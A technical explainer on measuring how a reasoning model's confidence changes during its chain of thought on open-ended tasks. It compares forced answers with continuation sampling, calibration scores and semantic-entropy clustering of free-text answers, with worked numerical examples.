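# Measuring how a language model's confidence changes as it reasons on open-ended tasks

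## What confidence during reasoning means when there is no answer list

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Researchers attach a confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to the model's answer. Measuring confidence at several points in the trace, rather than only at the end, gives a confidence trajectory, which shows whether support for an answer grew, fell or stayed level as the trace got longer. The simplest way to do this uses multiple-choice tests, where the question lists every possible answer. Many questions people ask language models have no such list, and parts of the method don't work without one.

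Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B the problem 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, with no options to choose from. The correct answer is −50, since the numbers form fifty pairs that each sum to −1. Wang and Zhu chose nine points on each of the model's traces, called checkpoints, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. The part of the trace up to a checkpoint is called a prefix. When they made the model answer immediately from the prefix at the 10% checkpoint, it gave 50. They also let it continue reasoning from the same prefix eight separate times, and all eight runs ended at −50. The two procedures therefore give opposite answers about how confident the model was in −50 at that checkpoint.

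People take such measurements mainly to save computation, to catch unreliable answers and to study the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculated that stopping the model DeepSeek-R1 once its measured confidence reached 95% would keep 97% of its performance on a general-knowledge test and save 68% of the tokens. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a finished trace is cut partway and the rest is generated again, correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones. Researchers study the reasoning itself because they doubt whether the written steps produce the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if the trace only justifies an answer the model already had, confidence in that answer should be high from the start and barely move. They also warned that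 flat confidence is weak proof, because a trace can describe the model's computation accurately without changing its result.

### The multiple-choice procedure

Boppana and colleagues cut the trace at a paragraph break and add a prompt that asks for the final choice, A, B, C or D. They then read the model's logit, or raw score, for each of the four letters as the next token. Finally, a softmax turns the four scores into probabilities that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

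Suppose the sum above had come with the options (A) −100, (B) −50, (C) 0 and (D) 50, and that the logits at some checkpoint were 0, 2, 0 and 1. These are invented figures. Then

P(B) = e² / (e⁰ + e² + e⁰ + e¹) = 7.39 / 12.11 = 0.61

and D gets 0.22, while A and C get 0.08 each. Doing the same at the next paragraph break gives the next point of the trajectory. Lewis-Lim and colleagues define the trajectory as c₀, c₁, …, c_N, where c_i is the probability, after the first i reasoning steps, of the answer that the model eventually gives. The researcher therefore has to wait for the trace to end before knowing which answer to follow. A rising line also says little about whether that answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) plots the same kind of curve for a model that reasons about images, and the curves for correct and incorrect final answers nearly coincide.

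### Where the procedure breaks down

Cutting the trace and prompting for an answer work just as well on free-text questions, but the scores are harder to interpret. The four probabilities above sum to one because the test allows only four answers. Without options, the model can produce any string of text, and nobody can add up the scores of all possible strings. Boppana and colleagues chose multiple-choice tests partly because they could then train classifiers to pick among four letters, without having to decode the meaning of a free answer.

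Sampling answers from the model can reveal missing options, but some may never appear in the samples. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a forecasting model's sampled answers with its token scores. In the scores, they found complete, plausible answers that never appeared in fifty sampled runs. An estimate from those runs would have given these answers a probability of zero.

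A model's probability for an answer also depends on its wording, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of each token in turn. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but ranked "Canada" above the rarer "U.S. of A." The probability for one country was split among its different names. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "USA", 0.25 to "United States" and 0.35 to "Canada". The likeliest string is "Canada", although the United States has 0.55 in total. The usual remedy is to group answers by meaning before counting them, which is the basis of semantic entropy.

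The set of candidate answers can also change while the model is reasoning. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, marked every sentence in which three open models reached an answer they could have stopped at. The models proposed only one distinct answer in 84–89% of traces, repeating it five to nine times on average, and two or more in the other 11–16%. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice science and general knowledge, so the proportions may differ on other tasks. A change of confidence matters most in the traces with more than one answer, and a list of candidates drawn up at the first checkpoint would miss any answer that appeared later.

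### Four quantities that share a name

A forced answer is what the model gives when it is stopped at a checkpoint and made to answer. Repeating this many times from the same prefix gives an answer distribution from forced answers, which is the probability of each distinct answer if reasoning ended there. Wang and Zhu took only one forced answer per checkpoint, using the most likely token at each step, so for the sum they recorded the answer 50 but not its probability.

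Continuation sampling lets the model finish its reasoning many times from the same prefix and records the final answers. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give the formal definition. For a question Q and the first k tokens of the trace,

p_k(a) = P(final answer = a | Q, first k tokens)

averaged over every way the reasoning could go on. Nobody can enumerate those ways, so the estimate comes from samples. Eight runs out of eight put p(−50) at 1 for the sum, though a true share of 0.8 would also produce eight matches about one time in six. Keeping the whole distribution has an advantage over boiling it down to one figure for how spread out it is. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues show a trace in which the answer 12 leads at first and 18 later overtakes it. A measure of spread can have the same value before and after the switch.

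Forced answers and continuations give different distributions often enough to matter. Across 500 mathematics problems at the 10% checkpoint, Wang and Zhu found that at least six of eight continuations were correct on 70% of problems, while the forced answer was correct on 34%. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, deliberately produced a gap by inserting a sentence into a small model's trace at 90 points where it already had the right answer. The sentence claimed there was an error and named a wrong answer. Forced answers immediately after the insertion were right 32% of the time. Continuations from the same points reached the right answer 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the insertion.

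Stated confidence is the probability the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that what this number refers to depends on when the model is asked. Before any reasoning, it can only be an estimate of whether the model will solve the problem. After the answer, it refers to that answer and the reasoning behind it. In the middle of a trace, it could mean either, unless the prompt specifies which. There is also evidence that the number partly reflects how committed the model is to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide separately whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted that later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

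The fourth quantity is the probability that an answer is right, estimated without relying on the model's own statements. One way to estimate it is with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and is trained on past answers marked right or wrong. The estimate must specify whether it concerns the answer available now or the one the model will eventually give. Zhou and colleagues describe two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. The answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would therefore improve the first trace's chance of being right and reduce the second's, but the 50% figure is the same for both. Estimating either probability requires an answer key, to train the probe or to check it. The two answer distributions are computed without a key, so they can be fully concentrated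 on a wrong answer.

All four differed from one another in forecasting experiments by Sarfati and colleagues, which used questions about real events with short free-text answers. They ran an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model ten times on each of 296 questions, at several sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). As the temperature rose, the share of runs agreeing on the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the model's stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%. A probe on the same model gave probabilities much closer to the actual rate of success than the stated ones. They also made a larger model of the same family answer before any reasoning, and this answer matched the model's usual final answer on 67% of questions.

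### Scoring confidence against correctness

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the standard scores need only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The table applies these scores to five invented answers, two of them right, first with the model's stated confidence, then with the same figures lowered by 0.49, and then with a constant 0.40.

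| | Right? | Stated | Lowered by 0.49 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Answer 2 | no | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Answer 3 | yes | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Answer 4 | no | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Answer 5 | no | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Expected calibration error | | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

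ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

With the stated figures, answers 1 and 2 fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, which has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.50. Answers 3 to 5 fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, which has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.33. Weighting each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the answers gives 2/5 × 0.45 + 3/5 × 0.52 = 0.49, where zero would be perfect calibration.

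The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The score here is (0.01² + 0.91² + 0.11² + 0.85² + 0.81²) / 5 = 0.44. A lower score is better, and confident errors raise it the most.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs. Of the right answers, answer 1 outranks all three wrong ones and answer 3 outranks two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

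The stated confidences therefore separate right answers from wrong ones well but are badly calibrated. Lowering them all by the same amount fixes most of the calibration error without changing their order, so the AUROC stays the same. A constant confidence of 0.40 has a perfect ECE because it equals the overall accuracy, but it does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The table's ECE of 0.03 for the lowered confidences was calculated with answers 1 and 2 in one bin and answers 3 to 5 in the other. With bins that start at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the ECE for the same predictions is 0.27. Using only five answers exaggerates this effect, but large samples do not remove it.

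The same split between ranking and calibration appeared in Sarfati and colleagues' test of the 8-billion-parameter forecaster. The probe and the stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so either can be used to rank forecasts. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence, largely because forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. The probe is therefore better for decisions that depend on the probability itself.

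At a checkpoint partway through a trace, researchers must also choose which answer to grade as right or wrong. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) scores the confidence at each step against the correctness of the final answer, which it acknowledges is a mismatch for early steps. This choice can determine the result. Suppose a method had reported a confidence of 0.9 for the sum at the 10% checkpoint. Its Brier score would be 0.81 if scored against the forced answer, 50, but 0.01 if scored against the answer that all eight continuations reached.

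## Getting answers from an unfinished chain of reasoning

To measure confidence partway through a reasoning trace, a researcher has to choose where to cut the trace and whether to collect forced answers or continuations from that point. These choices determine what a confidence trajectory can show, and they can change the compute required by a factor of several hundred.

### Where to cut the trace

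Wang and Zhu place nine checkpoints at fixed percentages of the trace's length, from 10% to 90%. This makes it easy to average over traces of different lengths, but the percentages can't be calculated until the trace has ended, so they don't help in deciding when to stop a model that is still running. They also ignore content, so a cut can land in the middle of a multiplication. In an 8,000-token trace, a model could adopt an answer and drop it again within the 800 tokens between two checkpoints, and the trajectory wouldn't show it. The first checkpoint can also come too late. When Wang and Zhu tried finer checkpoints on 50 problems, agreement among the continuations had already reached 90% at the 2% mark.

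Cutting after a fixed number of tokens works while the model is still generating. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut every 64 tokens. Longer traces then get more checkpoints, and many cuts still fall mid-sentence. The choice of unit may not matter much for averages over many problems. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found consistent trends when they interrupted models at percentages, at sentence ends and at fixed token counts. Individual traces could still look quite different depending on the unit.

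Other researchers cut the reasoning at natural breaks in the text. Boppana and colleagues used paragraph breaks, which keeps the number of checkpoints small. But a model can propose, check and reject an answer within one paragraph, and the measurement would record only the end result. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose sentences because they are more coherent than single tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. Even a sentence can be too long for arithmetic, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also allows a cut at each calculation step.

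Forcing answers at shorter intervals produces noisier measurements. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence. On problems with numeric answers, they counted three to six brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed for at most three sentences and then changed back. They filtered these out by accepting a new answer only after it lasted a set number of consecutive sentences, which reduced the average number of answer changes per trace from between 7 and 14 to between 1 and 3. The filter also records every real change a few sentences late and removes any that the model quickly reverses.

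Traces can also be cut only at points where the model seems to change course or be unsure. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) splits them at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often introduce a correction or a new approach. A trace with none of these words counts as a single piece, however much the model's answer changed along the way. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) cuts at the token where the model's next-token probabilities indicated the least confidence. This is a good way to get varied continuations, which was the paper's aim, but it would give a biased measurement of confidence because it samples the trace where the model is most uncertain.

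### Forcing an answer

Forced answering goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, starting with no sentences, and asked for the single most likely answer each time. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The test took little compute and the answers were easy to read off, because all eight tasks were multiple choice and the chains averaged only four sentences.

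Current reasoning models write much longer traces, in a separate section that ends with a special marker. Datta and colleagues adapted the test to this format, and with free-text answers it works as follows:

1. Take the question and the prefix, and add the marker that closes the reasoning section.
2. Add the first words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Let the model complete the answer, up to a limit of perhaps 16 to 64 tokens.
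4. Repeat the third step with random sampling to get an answer distribution, or take the likeliest token each time to get a single answer.

The opening words in step 2 matter because closing the reasoning section does not reliably stop the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that when models were interrupted early on hard problems, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, sometimes making it ten times longer than usual. Supplying the start of the answer shortened replies on mathematics problems but also lowered accuracy. It made little difference on programming problems, because the models kept reasoning in their code comments. A forced answer to a long open-ended task may therefore contain a lot of new reasoning, so its length is worth recording.

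*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* allows 16 tokens for a reply and discards any reply that resumes the calculation instead of answering. The remaining replies are real forced answers, but they come only from checkpoints where the model answered. If models resume calculating mostly when they have no answer yet, discarding those replies makes the model look more settled than it was.

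The wording of the prompt also affects the answer, especially early in the trace. Mo and colleagues forced answers from the same prefixes with two differently worded prompts. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither prompt was clearly better, since their overall accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. If the model had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, both prompts should usually have produced it. Many early forced answers therefore seem to be placeholders that the model gives because the prompt requires an answer.

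A placeholder answer can persist through many checkpoints. On one mathematics problem, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the forced answer 37 at ten checkpoints in a row, and later reached the correct answer, 46, by further reasoning. Each of the ten matching answers came from a slightly longer version of the same text, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Mo and colleagues had two people label 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. The model had settled on that answer in only 25% of them. In 57% it had not reached a conclusion, and the other 19% were errors caused by the answer format.

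### Letting the model finish

In continuation sampling, the researcher leaves the reasoning section open after the prefix and adds nothing. The sampling settings should match those of the original trace, since a different temperature gives a different answer distribution. Runs that reach the length limit without an answer need a separate category, because dropping them favours answers the model reaches quickly. The researcher must also group free-text answers by meaning.

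The two methods can give very different results on a calculation that the model has set up but not carried out. Wang and Zhu gave Qwen3-32B the function f(x) = 2ˣ and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). From the inside out, the values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. At the 10% checkpoint, all eight continuations reached 256, while the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value. On the alternating sum from the previous section, the forced answer still had the wrong sign at the 80% checkpoint. Forced answers show what the model can answer with the work done so far, while continuations show where its reasoning is likely to end up after the remaining work.

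*Thought Anchors* compares forced answers with continuations, sentence by sentence. Bogdan and colleagues picked ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and at every sentence the researchers collected 100 answers by each method.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three, and the correct answer is 19. In the trace examined, the model started with an answer of 20, and the share of continuations ending at 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply.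 The forced answers did not show this reversal at all, because at sentence 13 the model had chosen a method that would give the right answer but had not yet done any of the arithmetic.

To measure how much a sentence matters, Bogdan and colleagues compared the answer distribution from continuations that keep the sentence with the distribution from continuations that replace it. The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only replacements with a clearly different meaning. They scored the difference between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

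D = Σ_a p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of answer a when the sentence is replaced and q(a) is its share when the sentence stays. Suppose 30% of runs end at 19 and 70% at 20 when the sentence is replaced, compared with 80% and 20% when it stays. These are invented figures. Then D = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58, where zero would mean that the sentence made no difference. With free-text answers, an answer that appears only among the replacements would make q(a) zero and D infinite, so the shares need a small correction.

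Which sentences appeared to matter most depended on the method. Forced answers changed most after sentences that carried out calculations, while continuations changed most after sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt about its earlier work. Bogdan and colleagues argue that continuations are more informative, because the result of a calculation is often already determined once the model has decided to do it. They found a similar pattern in a second model, but the evidence comes from ten problems, which they chose because the outcome was uncertain. On easier problems, almost every continuation would reach the same answer and few sentences could make a difference.

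In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud and colleagues generated one trace per problem, ran only one continuation from each cut and pooled the final answers from all the cuts. They tested seven models on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The most common answer in the pool was usually at least as accurate as the original trace's final answer, with gains of up to 13 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 10 on the 2025 problems. In two cases accuracy fell, by 7 and 3 points. The pooled answers also varied less on problems the model had solved correctly.

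Each year of the AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to four problems. Part of that gain probably comes from voting rather than the intermediate cuts. Al-Khalili and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve the 2024 problems from scratch 32 times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 69% to 80%. Hammoud and colleagues also allowed 8,192 new tokens per run, so a continuation from late in a trace had a larger total token budget than the original. Their method is useful for checking a finished answer, but it doesn't show how confidence changes during reasoning, because it produces a single answer per cut instead of a probability and pools the answers without keeping their order.

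Continuations can also succeed without any help from the prefix. Wang and Zhu ran a control in which the model attempted each problem from scratch eight times. On the mathematics test, a majority vote over these runs came within two points of the accuracy they got from continuations. A high share of correct continuations at the 10% checkpoint is therefore mostly evidence that the model can solve the problem, and is weak evidence about whether the first 10% of the trace settled anything. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the runs from scratch were 14–20 points less accurate, so the prefix did contribute there.

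The same control casts doubt on another of Wang and Zhu's results. Replacing 30% of the prefix tokens with random ones lowered the success of continuations by only 2.8 points, which they took as a sign that the answer was deeply embedded in the model's state. But a model that could solve the problem without the prefix would give the same result. Anyone using continuations should therefore include a checkpoint before any reasoning and compare later checkpoints with it.

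### What each method costs

Suppose a trace has 8,000 tokens and a researcher wants 20 checkpoints with 16 samples each. If the checkpoints are evenly spread, an average of 4,000 tokens remain after each one. Continuations tend to be about as long as the text they replace: Wang and Zhu measured 1.05 times the remaining length on mathematics problems. The total is then

20 × 16 × 4,000 = 1,280,000 generated tokens

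compared with 20 × 16 × 10 = 3,200 for forced answers of ten tokens.

| Method | Generated tokens | Compared with the original trace |
|---|---|---|
| One forced answer per checkpoint | 200 | 0.025 times |
| 16 forced answers per checkpoint | 3,200 | 0.4 times |
| 16 continuations per checkpoint | 1,280,000 | 160 times |

Sixteen samples still give only a rough estimate. If half of possible continuations lead to a given answer, the estimated share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or about 12 percentage points. With 100 samples, the error falls to 5 points, but the number of tokens rises to 8 million. By the same arithmetic, the continuations for *Thought Anchors* would have taken about 30 million tokens per trace. Boppana and colleagues note that resampling on this scale can require a prohibitive amount of compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or for very long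 traces.

These figures exclude the computation needed to read the prefix. Mo and colleagues counted only generated tokens because a server can store its computations for the original trace and reuse them at every checkpoint. Without this storage, the model has to read an average of 4,000 tokens for each of the 320 samples. That adds 1.28 million input tokens to either method, so forced answering loses much of its computational advantage.

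Some designs need far fewer continuations but measure something narrower. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a model decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 traces for each version of an application, ran one continuation from every sentence, and averaged the results over sentences with similar content. This estimates the typical effect of a kind of remark, such as calling the applicant overqualified, but not the trajectory of a single trace. Al-Khalili and colleagues ran all 32 continuations from a single cut, which gives one point of a trajectory and used up to 30% fewer tokens than 32 complete runs. If the aim is only to stop early, sampling can end at the first checkpoint where enough continuations agree. For Wang and Zhu, this usually took nine model calls per problem, compared with 73 for a full set of checkpoints.

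### The objection to interruption

A reasoning model normally closes its own reasoning section when it has finished. Forced answering closes it early and adds words to the answer that the model did not choose, which rarely happens in ordinary use. A poor forced answer could therefore mean that the model has no answer yet, or that the interruption caused the error.

Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. They inserted sentences with a chosen meaning, such as an expression of doubt, into traces where a model was making a decision. Some sentences were off-policy, either handwritten or taken from other traces. They produced the others by resampling the model at the insertion point until it wrote a sentence with the chosen meaning. The off-policy sentences had effects close to zero on average,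 and the model often ignored them. The resampled sentences had much larger and more consistent effects. The experiment did not test forced-answer prompts, but these are off-policy by the same definition.

Wang and Zhu also blame the prompt. They tried five wordings at the 10% checkpoint, and forced answers did worse than continuations with every one, by 39 to 94 percentage points. The gap was smallest when the prompt opened the box in which these models usually write their final answer to a mathematics problem, so familiar wording helps. Wang and Zhu support their explanation by showing that the gap cannot be larger than the total variation distance between the two answer distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. But this is true of any two distributions, so it cannot show that the prompt caused the gap. Even a natural interruption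 would produce a gap if the model still had calculations to do. This evidence is therefore not enough to support the claim in the paper's title that models "know the answer before they can say it".

Forced answers take little enough compute to collect at every sentence, and under some conditions they agree well with other measurements. In Wang and Zhu's tests, the gap between the methods fell below 5 points by the 70% checkpoint. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers predicted the eventual choice about as well as probes did in two large models but less well in smaller ones, and they suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the reason. Their tests were multiple choice, so the result may not carry over to free-text answers.

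Forced answers are also more useful when the researcher measures the model's confidence in them as well as recording their content. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 rules that stop a model once its recent forced answers agree. They compared these with DEER, an existing method that prompts the model for a trial answer at natural boundaries in the reasoning and stops it if it gives that answer a high probability. When each saved about 28% of the tokens, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best agreement rule lowered it by 6.0. For some purposes, a forced answer is the right measurement. For example, someone who has to stop a model at a deadline needs to know how good its answer would be at that moment, which continuations don't measure.

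### What access each method needs

Forced answering and continuation sampling both require the raw text of the trace and permission to place text inside the model's reply, which developers call prefilling. For forced answering, the researcher must be able to close the reasoning section and start the answer. For continuation sampling, the model must be able to resume an open reasoning section from supplied text. Neither method requires the model's weights or activations. Token probabilities are optional, but they can replace some of the repeated sampling in forced answering.

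Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw reasoning and intervene in it. Many commercial providers hide the raw reasoning or don't let callers intervene in it, so Wu and colleagues could not run their main tests on closed models. They instead had GPT-5.4-Mini write its thinking in a visible part of its answer, but they warn that this does not faithfully reproduce an interruption of the model's own reasoning. A provider's summary of the hidden reasoning is not an adequate substitute either, because the model did not generate its answer from the summary.

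If a provider shows the reasoning but forbids prefilling, a researcher can paste the prefix into a new message and ask for an answer. The model then treats the prefix as user input and may start a new chain of reasoning before it replies. The researcher can also give the prefix to an open-weight model, but the resulting answer distribution reflects that model's confidence. The researcher can still run the whole problem many times on the original model, but this gives the answer distribution only at the zero checkpoint.

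## Grouping free-form answers by meaning

Forced answering and continuation sampling both produce a list of strings. To turn the list into an answer distribution, the researcher has to decide which strings give the same answer. This is easy for numbers, which a program can convert to a standard format and compare. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "USA" and "United States".

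### The semantic entropy algorithm

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as more answers share it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures the spread over meanings instead of strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised the calculation, which works as follows:

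1. Sample N answers to the same question, often ten.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing cluster. Two answers match if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Add the answer to the cluster it matches, or start a new cluster if it matches none.
4. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster, and divide by the total for all the sampled answers. This gives p(c), the probability of cluster c.
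5. Compute H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c).

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (using natural logarithms) if all three count as separate answers. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

Step 4 needs token probabilities, which some providers do not supply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each cluster, p(c) = n_c / N, and it performed about as well. Counting is better for continuations even when token probabilities are available. In the formal model of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, the answer's probability is conditional on the complete trace before it. At the end of a trace, that probability can be close to 1 whichever answer the trace reached,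 so it is a poor measure of how often traces reach that answer. Forced answers at a checkpoint all follow the same prefix, so their token probabilities can be compared.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on a 30-billion-parameter model, with ten samples per question. On TriviaQA, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the clusters alone gave 0.79, because the model produced an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.69 for entropy over strings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models in both studies predate current ones, which produce long reasoning traces.

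Semantic entropy has since become the standard baseline, and several newer methods beat it. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) ranks ten methods by how well they flagged wrong answers from five models. Two of the methods estimate the number of distinct meanings, allowing for meanings missing from the sample. Both ranked above all but one of the other methods that need only sampled text. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the number of different answers the model gives, which any of these methods can count only after deciding which answers match.

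### Deciding whether two answers match

Kuhn and colleagues compared answers using DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label one statement as implying, contradicting or being neutral towards another. They attached the question to each answer because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and cannot imply another. They labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

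Even these error rates matter when clustering takes many comparisons. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the algorithm must make nine correct matches to put them in one cluster. With 92.7% accuracy and independent errors, it would succeed only about half the time (0.927⁹ = 0.51). Real errors probably concentrate on certain kinds of phrasing, so the algorithm would cluster the answers to some questions perfectly and make many mistakes on others.

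A common error is to separate answers that differ only in detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the algorithm put the answers in two clusters and treated the model as uncertain. For short answers about claims in biographies, they used a looser rule that matches two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other.

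The looser rule would merge these dates, but it makes the clusters depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998". The year matches both dates, but the dates contradict each other. If the year comes first, both dates join its cluster, whereas if it comes last, the dates have already formed two clusters.

Comparing embeddings avoids running a classifier on every pair of answers. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and two answers match if the cosine similarity of their lists exceeds a threshold. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.8, while *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) sets it at 0.7 with a different embedding model. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) chooses the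 number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are. Its scores were competitive with entailment on five datasets, but Raveendran and colleagues tuned two thresholds for each combination of model and dataset using questions with known answers, which a new task may not have.

Grouping answers by embedding similarity is risky when a small difference in wording changes the meaning. Farquhar and colleagues mention a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The two answers differ by one letter, so a similarity threshold could easily merge them and make the model look certain.

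The third option is to ask a general-purpose language model. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first implied the second. They chose it for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements. DeBERTa had slightly lower recall, so it missed more true matches and tended to split clusters. But DeBERTa with the looser rule worked better than the alternatives on the short answers about biographies. Researchers can also tell a language-model judge how much detail matters, for example that the year is enough.

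These methods can also be combined. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) first merges identical strings, then answers with very similar embeddings, and finally answers that an entailment classifier matches. Merging identical strings is safe and saves many comparisons. The embedding step carries the same risk as any embedding threshold, so it needs a strict cut-off. All of these methods are for answers that make a single claim. Longer answers can partly agree, so they need a different treatment.

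### Keeping the same clusters across checkpoints

Running the algorithm separately at each checkpoint produces a series of entropies, which can hide a change in the leading answer. The matcher could also merge two phrasings at one checkpoint and separate them at another. To avoid both problems, the researcher can pool the answers from all checkpoints, cluster them once, and then count how many answers from each checkpoint fall into each cluster:

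p_k(c) = n_k(c) / N_k

where n_k(c) is the number of answers from checkpoint k in cluster c, and N_k is the number of answers sampled at that checkpoint. Forced answers and continuations can share one set of clusters, as long as the researcher counts them separately.

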